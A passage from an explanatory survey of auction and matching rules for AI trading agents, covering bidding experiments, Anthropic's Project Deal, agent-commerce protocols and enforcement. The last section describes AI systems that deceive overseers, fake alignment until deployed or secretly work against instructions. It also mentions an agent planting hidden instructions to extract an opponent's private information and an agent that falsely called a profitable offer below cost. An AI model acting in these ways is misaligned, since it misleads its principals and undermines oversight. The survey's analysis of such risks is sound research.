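Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in deferred acceptance, a procedure for assigning students to schools. Each student ranks the schools and applies to the first on the list. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority, and rejected students apply to their next choice until no one is rejected. Honest ranking is a dominant strategy for students, because a rejection never hurts their chances at the next school. Agents given the standard explanation put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong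 order. A short text saying that "rejections only redirect, never eliminate" cut this to 0.2%, while a prompt to think one step ahead raised it to 7.8%.

### More capable models and a reworded rule

More capable models don't need most of this help. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini bid their exact values or very close to them, often after writing out a proof that bidding honestly is a dominant strategy. Claude Sonnet 5 did too under the standard wording.

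Zhu and colleagues then reworded the second-price rule, calling the winner's payment a "price to win" set by the other bids. The GPT-5 models still bid honestly. Claude Sonnet 5's bids were now off by $8.70 on average, because it had often correctly derived the best strategy for a first-price auction instead. With three bidders, that strategy is to bid two-thirds of the item's value, so an agent that values the item at $30 would bid $20. An agent that bids this way against two honest rivals would lose an item it should have won in about a fifth of auctions and give up about a quarter of its average gain.

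The new description was accurate, and the payoffs had not changed. A rule-maker therefore can't predict from a proof of truthfulness how a given model will bid, even if the model can reproduce the proof. The rule-maker has to test the wording on the models likely to take part, and test it again when programmers switch to new ones.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, found an equally sharp difference between two small models in a second-price auction. In 30 auctions each, the agent with the highest value always won. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value of 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. These errors cost the owner nothing, because the agent still won and its own bid did not affect the price, so checking only who won would not have revealed them. But against a rival with a value of 80, a bid of 75 would have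 lost an item that the agent could have bought for 10 less than its value.

### Central rules or free negotiation

In Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino's *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that submitted rankings to a central procedure generally got more efficient matches than agents that negotiated freely. Their matches were also more stable. In matching theory, a match is stable when no two participants would both rather have each other than the partners they got. The researchers presented the same kind of matching problem as a labor market, high-school admissions and the allocation of nursery places.

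The agents reported their preferences honestly much more often than people had in comparable experiments with deferred acceptance. They were also more honest than people under EADA, a more efficient variant that does not guarantee that honesty is a dominant strategy. A third procedure, top trading cycles, does guarantee this, but it did not always produce more honesty than EADA.

The agents' honesty therefore did not simply follow the incentives. Perhaps the models tend to report the preferences in their prompts whether or not doing so is to their advantage. If so, a rule-maker who relied on this tendency would be in the same position as Shoham and Tennenholtz with their social laws, because a programmer could instruct an agent to look for lies that benefit its owner. Under a procedure that makes honesty a dominant strategy, the owner would gain nothing from those instructions.

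Albayaydh and Zhao tested a milder form of structure. The A2A standard lets agents from different companies exchange messages, but it does not check whether the deals they make are good. In their experiment, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. The first agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second valued them in reverse. Giving each agent all of its preferred good produces the highest total value, 400. Splitting both goods equally looks fair but yields only 300, or 75% of the maximum.

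The agents either talked freely, had to use a fixed format for offers and replies, or used that format with software that rejected any message breaking the rules. Each figure below covers up to 30 negotiations and counts only those that ended in a deal.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75.3% | 76.1% |
| Fixed format | 75.8% | 83.5% |
| Fixed format with checking | 78.2% | 82.8% |

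In free conversation, both models created about as much value as an equal split would have. The fixed format helped Llama 4 Scout find better trades but made little difference to the smaller model. Every negotiation in the fixed format ended in a deal, compared with 90% and 93% of the free conversations. But when Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three failures, they found that two were agreements their scoring software had missed. The stronger evidence for the format is therefore the better deals it helped Llama 4 Scout reach.

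### What agents should know about each other

In the double auction described earlier, a buyer and a seller each named a price, and they missed worthwhile trades because each was unsure of the other's value. A double auction can also have several traders on each side. In a common version, the auctioneer ranks bids from highest to lowest and asking prices from lowest to highest, then pairs them in that order. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its bid and asking price, as before, and trading stops at the first pair whose bid is below the asking price.

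In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested how information affects trading in 30 markets, each with three buyers and three sellers running on the same model. In one condition, agents knew their own value or cost and how the buyers and sellers ranked. In the other, they knew everyone's exact values and costs. Full information lowered the total gains from trade for nine of the ten models, although one might expect better-informed traders to miss fewer trades. The table shows the gains for five of the models as a share of the maximum.

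| Model | Rankings only | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The agents lost these gains by asking for too much. Suppose an item is worth $80 to a buyer and costs a seller $30. If both know this, the buyer may bid $40 while the seller asks for $70, so they don't trade and lose a combined gain of $50. Full information reduced the number of trades most clearly in markets where every worthwhile trade offered a large gain. Where at least one offered only a small gain, leaving the agents less to bargain over, several models completed more trades when given exact figures.

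Game theory does not predict that this pair will trade either. If both name the same price, anywhere from $30 to $80, neither can gain by changing it alone, but the buyer prefers the low end and the seller the high end. Two companies could agree at a standards meeting to split the difference, but agents that each submit one price without talking cannot. So the failures are not evidence that the models reasoned badly, and a more capable model would not necessarily avoid them. All ten models ran with little time to reason, which may also have affected the results.

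The result also held when the researchers paired four models from different companies with one another. Exact figures reduced the gains in all six combinations, by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a smaller test with four models, when only buyers or only sellers received the figures, that side's share of the gains rose. Varian's worry about a buying agent that reveals its owner's limit applies to these agents too.

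Hiding information sometimes reduces agents' gains. Erdogan and colleagues also had pairs of agents swap goods, which required them to find a good exchange and agree on how to share the benefit. With two kinds of goods, learning the other side's exact values instead of its rankings lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised GPT-6 Luna's from 68.9% to 79.0%. With ten kinds of goods, good exchanges were harder to find, so learning the exact values raised the gains for nine of the ten models.

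Using a separate mediator avoided the conflict. The mediator learned all the values and proposed an exchange that both agents could accept or refuse, and the gains came close to the maximum for the four models tested. This let the mediator use the values to find a good exchange without letting the agents use them to bargain harder. However, the researchers gave the mediator the true values. If agents had to report their own, they might lie to get a better proposal.

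The order of moves had an even larger effect in another test, where a buyer and a seller knew each other's limits and bargained over a single item. When one GPT-5.1 agent could make an offer and the other could only accept or refuse it, sellers who made the offer took an average of 97.3% of the gain in the deals they reached, while sellers who responded got 0.4%. With six messages instead of two, these shares changed to 74.5% and 32.6%. The protocol largely determined who benefited, even though nobody had programmed a bargaining strategy.

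The agents also made mistakes that an ordinary program would avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making offer in 13 of 270 negotiations, and in 11 of those it had written in its notes that it should refuse. In a negotiation with a GPT-5.1 buyer, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 noted that an offer of 25 would be profitable, then told the buyer the offer was below cost. It later refused 26 as well, and both sides earned nothing.

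### Leaving the bidding to another program

A programmer can avoid such mistakes by not letting the language model choose the bids. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, gave each agent a language model to do the work and a small neural network, trained on the agent's profits, to set its bids. They did this partly because language models estimate their own costs and chances of success poorly.

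Their agents complete a task in stages. The agent that wins an auction buys the unfinished work, improves it and sells it to the next agent in another auction. The agent that finishes the task collects a reward. Suppose the two highest bids for some unfinished work are 90 and 80 cents. The three rules that Gemp and colleagues compared would divide the money as follows.

| Rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Platform adds |
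|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 90 cents | 90 cents | nothing |
| Second-price | 80 cents | 90 cents | 10 cents |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | 80 cents | 80 cents | nothing |

The second-price rule needs a subsidy, much as VCG did with one buyer and one seller. The problem is worst when only one agent can do the next stage. In a simulated chain of translators, the platform would have had to add as much as 88 cents to a single sale, for a task that paid $1. Under the other two rules, the lone buyer paid almost nothing, so earlier agents could not cover their costs and the chain collapsed. With four competitors at each stage, all the bidding methods Gemp and colleagues tested kept the chain going. They used the first-price rule for their later experiments because it needs no subsidy and passes more money back along the chain.

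In one of those experiments, agents with access to different document collections competed to help answer questions. All of them used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and together they succeeded 73.4% of the time for about 0.10 cents per question. The same model working alone succeeded 48.4% of the time for 0.03 cents, and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 78.8% of the time for about 1.06 cents. With the language model unchanged, the market's success rate fell to 40.0% when the bidding networks used a different learning method that made them bid too low.

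In this experiment, Gemp and colleagues fixed the bids under the two Vickrey rules at the networks' estimated values, so only the first-price agents had a bidding strategy to learn. The experiment therefore does not show which rule makes agents honest. A programmer in a real market could change the bids that were fixed here.

### Trading for real people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted offers and haggled in ordinary language, without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

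Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run counted. In two runs, it randomly assigned each person Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

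The owners' instructions seemed to matter much less. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether it sold an item or on how much it paid as a buyer. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that difference disappeared after Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices their owners had set. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on models because the owners chose their own instructions, and those who asked for tough bargaining may have differed from the others in ways that hid its effect.

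Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) dealt with this weakness. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and their agents then traded the books. Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected the results more than the instructions did. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of Financial Times reporting, says that agents told to be tough still did slightly better, and that some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their owners liked less so that everybody would get one.

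Anthropic concluded that agents' limited knowledge of their owners held back the Project Swap market more than poor trading did. Each owner ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with the owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic considered this good for such a short conversation. A truthful mechanism would not have solved the problem of missing information, because it gives an agent reason to report what it believes its owner wants, and that belief may be wrong.

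### What the programmer still decides

Prompts can matter despite the results of Project Deal. A single added sentence greatly improved bids and school rankings in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, and small changes of wording moved prices in Fish and colleagues' study of collusion between language-model sellers. Anthropic notes some tension between Project Deal and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did. One likely reason for the disagreement is that most of the added sentences that helped told agents how the rules worked, while the instructions in Project Deal mainly set a bargaining style. Anthropic also tested only its own models, which may respond to such instructions differently from others.

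Still, if the model matters most, the obvious response to the rules of a market like Project Deal is to pay for a better model, rather than to write a better strategy as the programmers Zlotkin and Rosenschein had in mind would. Part of Opus's gain came from the people it traded with, so if everybody upgraded, much of the advantage would disappear and the cost would remain, as in the race for faster connections to the stock exchange.

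Rules that make honesty a dominant strategy could reduce this advantage. In a second-price auction, no model can do better than one that reports its owner's value correctly, and even Llama 4 Scout, a small model, did this. The programmer could even use the language model only to find out what the owner wants, then submit the bid with a few lines of ordinary code. A protocol that accepts only numbers also prevents some kinds of manipulation. The same Chinese account describes more than 180,000 negotiations that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran between AI agents. In one, an agent hid instructions in a message to try to trick its opponent into revealing private information.

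Project Deal did not include such a mechanism, so it cannot show how much of Opus's advantage would have remained under one. Many of its trades would also have been hard to express as numbers. For example, one agent arranged for a colleague to spend a day with its owner's dog.

Incentives also work only if somebody notices the results, because an owner who cannot tell that an agent is doing badly has no reason to replace it. People in Project Deal rated the fairness of their deals almost identically whether Opus or Haiku had made them, with averages of 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Programmers can find out how well an agent performs by running it many times with values they have chosen themselves, because they then know what the best result would have been.

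## Who sets the rules and how agents are held to them

Mechanism design usually assumes that the rule-maker's aims are acceptable, that it can tell the agents apart, and that the agents must follow the rules. Zlotkin and Rosenschein could assume all of this for their standards meeting because the companies wrote the rules for their own use, knew one another and had someone to enforce their deals. Companies are now writing real standards for AI agents that shop, pay and manage accounts for people, and these conditions are much harder to meet there.

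### What the new standards cover

In October 2026, Meta and the software company Sierra announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", with partners including Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. It governs how a person's own AI agent uses a company's website or other services. Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* says that companies currently either block the agent or let it sign in as the customer and do anything the customer could.

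Under the protocol, a company publishes a file that describes how agents can connect and what access they can request. The customer signs in on the company's own page and decides how much of that access to grant. A hotel might let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the customer signs in, and require the customer's approval for a booking.

Sierra released version 1.0 of the Personal Agent Protocol on November 13 and said it was active for all users of Meta's agent, Muse, and all Shopify merchants. But 박정환's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that three Shopify stores checked four days later still had version 0.4 files, which an agent built only for version 1.0 cannot use.

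Other standards cover payment and shopping. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets agents complete purchases for shoppers and launched with the support of more than 60 other companies, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from Stripe and OpenAI, coordinates checkout and the secure sharing of payment credentials. The Universal Commerce Protocol lets merchants and agents discover which shopping functions the other side supports, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF).

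The A2A standard for messages between agents separates rules from strategy, much as Zlotkin and Rosenschein did. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) explains that agents publish what they can do but need not reveal their plans, tools or prompts.

None of these descriptions includes a rule for bargaining or for deciding who gets a scarce good. An agent could use a Poppy conversation to haggle over a refund, but the protocol only carries the messages. In mechanism design terms, the standards specify some of the actions open to an agent and leave the outcome function to each company.

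In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Irene Aldridge matches questions about a resource with the standards that answer them and calls allocation the "missing layer".

| Question | Standard |
|---|---|
| Can the agent reach the resource? | Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data |
| Can the agent pay for it? | x402, which lets a server state its terms and collect a payment in digital currency |
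| Is the agent's claimed identity genuine, and what is its record? | ERC-8004, a draft for public registries of agents and feedback about them |
| Who gets the resource when many agents want it? | None |

Aldridge is right about the standards, but most companies already sell by a default rule of fixed price, first come, first served. That works well while there is enough for everyone, but if a thousand agents want the last ten concert tickets, their programmers have the same reason to compete on speed as the stock traders did.

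Aldridge's own proposal does not yet fill the gap. Each shopping agent reports how much its owner cares about a few features, such as price and battery life, and a program matches agents to products. In a simulated sale of ten pairs of headphones, a computer search found a false report that would have made one agent better off. In another test, only 22 of 100 random markets met a condition the method needs to guarantee a fair result.

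### Rule-makers with a stake

A company can profit from an open standard without charging for it. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, argues that the money tends to go to whoever controls how agents find companies, which permissions they get by default and who sees their sessions. Most customers will accept the recommended defaults, so whoever chooses them effectively sets the rules.

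Retailers also set rules. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reports that Walmart planned to let customers choose a spending limit for their agents, from $50 to $200, or approve each purchase themselves. In PYMNTS's own research, 80% of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on sales through agents. The profit-maximizing broker described earlier shows why such financial interests matter, since rules that made honesty the dominant strategy still gave the broker half of the gains from trade.

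Control over the order of trades can be just as valuable. Batches were supposed to protect traders from faster rivals, but on the Ethereum blockchain they give the advantage to the "block builder", who decides the order in which a batch of transactions takes effect. Suppose a trading pool holds 100 tokens and $10,000, and sets its prices so that the number of tokens times the number of dollars stays constant. A customer who buys 10 tokens should pay $1,111. A builder who sees the order coming can buy 10 tokens first at that price, which raises the customer's bill to $1,389, and then sell them back for $1,389, making $278 at the customer's expense.

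Competition between rule-makers can limit such abuses. A lone seller can raise revenue by setting a high minimum price, even though some items then go unsold. Preston McAfee showed in 1993 that when many sellers compete for the same buyers, each does best by holding an auction with a minimum price equal to the seller's own value for the item. Agents that can compare sellers in seconds should strengthen this competition.

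For now, agents have several standards to choose from. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that Stripe and Shopify also back a rival protocol run by Visa. *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (poppy.md, 2026) lists another, PACT, which launched on the same day as Poppy to solve the same problem. But without a common standard, according to AP2's specification, merchants would have to support many incompatible systems and shoppers' agents would work only in some stores. A single standard would avoid these problems but leave agents with no alternative if its rules became unfair.

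### An auctioneer who invents a bid

Good rules are of little use if the person applying them can secretly break them. Suppose two bidders each value an item at between $0 and $100, with all values equally likely. The auctioneer holds a sealed second-price auction with a minimum price of $50, which maximizes expected revenue. The bids are $90 and $60, so the winner should pay $60. But only the auctioneer sees the bids, so the auctioneer can claim that the second bid was $89. The winner then pays $29 too much and cannot tell, because the rival might really have bid $89.

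In *Credible Auctions* (2020), Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li call a mechanism credible if the auctioneer never gains by breaking the rules in a way that no bidder could detect. A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays its own bid, which the auctioneer cannot change without the winner noticing.

An ascending auction with the right minimum price is credible too, because the auctioneer has to invent bids without knowing how high the winner would go. Suppose the rival drops out at $60 and the auctioneer fakes bids until the price reaches $70. If the remaining bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $60 to $100, there is a 25% chance that this bidder also drops out and the item goes unsold. Faking bids therefore lowers the auctioneer's average revenue from $60 to $52.50. Without the minimum price, the rival could drop out at $30, and faking bids up to $50 would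 then raise average revenue from $30 to about $36.

Akbarpour and Li proved that a revenue-maximizing auction of a single item can have at most two of the following properties.

| Auction | One round of sealed bids | Honesty is dominant | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

Software agents make it easier to choose an ascending auction. People may not want to sit through many rounds of bidding, but programs can finish them in moments. Most of the language models that Zhu and colleagues tested also bid more accurately in ascending auctions.

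Cryptography offers another solution. In a 2020 paper, Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg proposed a two-round auction in which bidders first submit coded bids that nobody can read or change, then reveal them. The auctioneer can still submit fake coded bids and reveal only the useful ones, but forfeits a deposit for each one left unrevealed. If the deposits are large enough, and under certain assumptions about bidders' values, the auction is credible and honest bidding remains optimal.

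### One bidder with two names

An auctioneer may also be unable to tell how many bidders there really are. Suppose one owner offers $100 for a pair of goods, and another values each good at $40. If both bid honestly under VCG, the first owner gets the pair and pays $80.

The second owner could instead enter two agents under different names and have each bid $100 for one of the goods. Together they outbid the rival. If either agent were absent, the best total for the others would still be $100, the same as with it present, so neither appears to harm the others and both pay nothing. The owner receives goods worth $80 for free, the seller loses $80, and the goods go to someone who values them less.

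The owner doesn't need to know exactly what the rival will offer, because higher false bids would also succeed against higher offers. The main risk comes from bidders who want only one good. If two such bidders had each offered $60 for a different good, the owner would have paid $120 for goods worth $80.

In a 2004 paper, Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara proved that no auction of several goods can always remove the incentive to make such false-name bids and produce an efficient outcome with voluntary participation. VCG does resist false names if the goods are, in a strict sense, substitutes for every bidder. The example fails this condition because the rival wants the goods only as a pair.

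A seller can avoid the problem by giving up some efficiency. Selling the pair as a single lot would work here but waste value if two bidders each wanted a different good. A fixed price of $45 per good also works, because bidding under extra names does not lower the price, but goods go unsold if the price is too high. Atsushi Iwasaki, Yokoo and colleagues showed in 2010 that, under mild assumptions, no auction that resists false names can guarantee more than 2/(*m* + 1) of the best total value when there are *m* goods. This limit is two-thirds for two goods and less than a fifth for ten.

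The seller could also charge a nonrefundable fee for each name. At $41 per name, the owner would pay $82 for two names to gain $80, but the fee would also keep out honest bidders who expected to gain less than $41.

Identity checks avoid these losses if they work. Home Depot says it will admit agents that identify both themselves and the customer they act for. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes a protocol that uses signed credentials and gives each user a different ID at each company, so that no company learns who the person is elsewhere. This protects privacy, but it may not stop one person from using two agent providers or opening two accounts. Identity checks also cannot prevent two real bidders from colluding.

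### Making a rule bind

Suppose an agent can gain $10 by breaking a rule, and the rule-maker catches 1 in 20 violations. A penalty deters the agent's owner only if it is more than $200, because the expected loss has to exceed the gain. Better detection reduces the penalty needed. If the rule-maker caught half of all violations, a penalty of just over $20 would be enough.

A rule-maker that imposes a fine needs a way to collect it. If it controls access, it can exclude an agent until the owner pays, but this has little effect on an owner who was about to leave anyway. A deposit avoids this problem because the rule-maker already holds the money. However, every honest owner then has to tie up $200 to prevent a $10 fraud, and small owners may be unable to afford the deposit.

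*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes that whoever deploys an AI agent post a bond. If the agent causes harm, the mechanism either destroys the bond or gives it to the people harmed. Compensation is fairer to them, but gives people an incentive to invent or exaggerate harm. Destroying the money removes that incentive, which is also why the Clarke tax has to leave the group. A rule-maker that kept forfeited bonds would have a similar incentive to invent violations.

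Reputation can deter cheating without a deposit. An agent that earns $2 per deal and expects another 200 deals has $400 to lose, so even a 5% chance of losing all that business outweighs a $10 gain from cheating. But this deterrent fails if the owner can start again under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that when names are easy to replace, a community has to treat all newcomers, including honest ones, with some distrust so that starting again is a disadvantage. An owner with several false names can also use them to praise one another, which would undermine a public registry of feedback unless it checked who had written each review.

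Under legal liability, an owner can lose assets beyond a deposit and does not have to put up money in advance. But a lawsuit is too slow and expensive for a $10 fraud, and it cannot recover much from an owner with few assets. A court also has to decide whether the owner, the programmer or the company that trained the model was at fault. Neely points out that a protocol can specify who may enter without settling who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. Deposits and exclusion are therefore better suited to small, frequent violations that software can detect, and liability to rare, serious harm.

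Good records make every kind of enforcement easier. Charles describes an extension in which a company proposes an action, the customer approves that exact version, and the agent then confirms it. But signed approvals and payments tied to them were still only planned when version 1.0 of the Personal Agent Protocol came out.

An agent can also follow a company's rules and still fail its owner. Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* lists a duty of loyalty among the issues that such standards raise, alongside authorization and evaluation. If a shopping agent's provider earns commissions from sellers, it may gain from a purchase that is bad for the owner. A truthful mechanism does not prevent this, because it makes honest reporting serve whatever interests the agent pursues, even if they are the provider's.

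### Equal budgets for unequal agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose designing whole markets for AI agents instead of letting them grow by accident. They call such a market a sandbox economy, and its permeability is how much it and the ordinary economy affect each other. They expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default. Their main example of the danger is the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in stock prices. A separate currency for agents might slow the spread of such a crisis.

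One proposal for fairness draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user gets the same amount of the agents' currency, and the agents bid for shared resources such as computing power, data and priority in a queue. The result should pass an "envy test", which means that no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover credits to their own. Suppose two users start with 100 credits each, and one agent buys computing time for 70 while the other buys access to a data set for 90. The result passes if the first user would not rather have the data set and 10 credits, and the second would not rather have the computing time and 30 credits.

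Honest bidding is harder to encourage with such a currency than with ordinary money. If leftover credits are worthless and an agent wants only one item, it should bid all 100 credits in a second-price auction, however little its owner cares about the item. Credits therefore need other uses. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, two agents want the same holiday accommodation, and one gives way in return for a payment it can spend on something more important to its user.

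Equal budgets also depend on reliable identities, since a user with two identities would get 200 credits. If users could buy credits with ordinary money, richer users would again have larger budgets. Yet Tomašev and colleagues accept that an agent economy completely sealed off from the ordinary one would be useless, and that no single actor can control how permeable it is.

They also acknowledge that better agents may bid more effectively even with equal budgets, and that the auction would neglect people who have no agent. Project Deal supports the first concern, because the stronger model got better prices there.

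### When the manager is also a program

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply incentives within a single system, where a supervisor program divides a task among other agents and combines their answers. One company may have built every part, so the early researchers would have expected the agents to be benevolent. Rauba and colleagues argue that this assumption is no longer safe, because language models have sometimes deceived people to pursue goals that nobody gave them.

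In economics, a principal delegates work to an agent that knows things the principal does not. The agent may hide what it is like before it gets the job (adverse selection) or hide what it does afterwards (moral hazard). Rauba and colleagues classify an AI system that pretends to share its developers' aims until they deploy it as a case of adverse selection, and one that secretly works against its instructions as a case of moral hazard.

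They suggest decision rules, which limit the possible outcomes, and transfer rules, which attach rewards or penalties to them. In their example, a gold mine brings in either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger amount from one-third to two-thirds. The owner cannot see how hard the miner works. Without a bonus, the miner has no reason to work hard, and the mine earns $1,000 on average. A $100 bonus for a good result is enough if the extra effort costs the miner no more than about $33, and it raises the owner's average profit to $1,433.

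One objection is that language models may not respond rationally to incentives. Rauba and colleagues reply that developers train models to optimize objectives, so the assumption of rationality fits models better than people. The bidding experiments make this reply less convincing, since GPT-4o hardly adjusted its bids when the payment rule changed.

Rauba and colleagues argue that complete monitoring is impractical because a supervisor can process only a limited amount of text, may be unable to interpret a model's internal calculations, and would gain little from delegating if it had to check every step. These are good reasons not to monitor everything, but random checks may be enough if failing one has serious consequences.

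Their answer to the objection that suitable mechanisms may not exist is weaker. They suggest research on reputation systems, tournaments and internal prediction markets, but do not test any of them. Decision rules are the safer part of the proposal. For example, Walmart's spending caps limit the damage an agent can do, whatever its goal.

Rules that rely on transfers, such as bonuses and fines, need somebody who cares about the transfer. A miner can spend a bonus, but a bonus may not influence a model unless the model was trained to seek such rewards. When agents have different owners, a fine can still work even if it doesn't influence the model, because the owner has to pay it and can replace the program.
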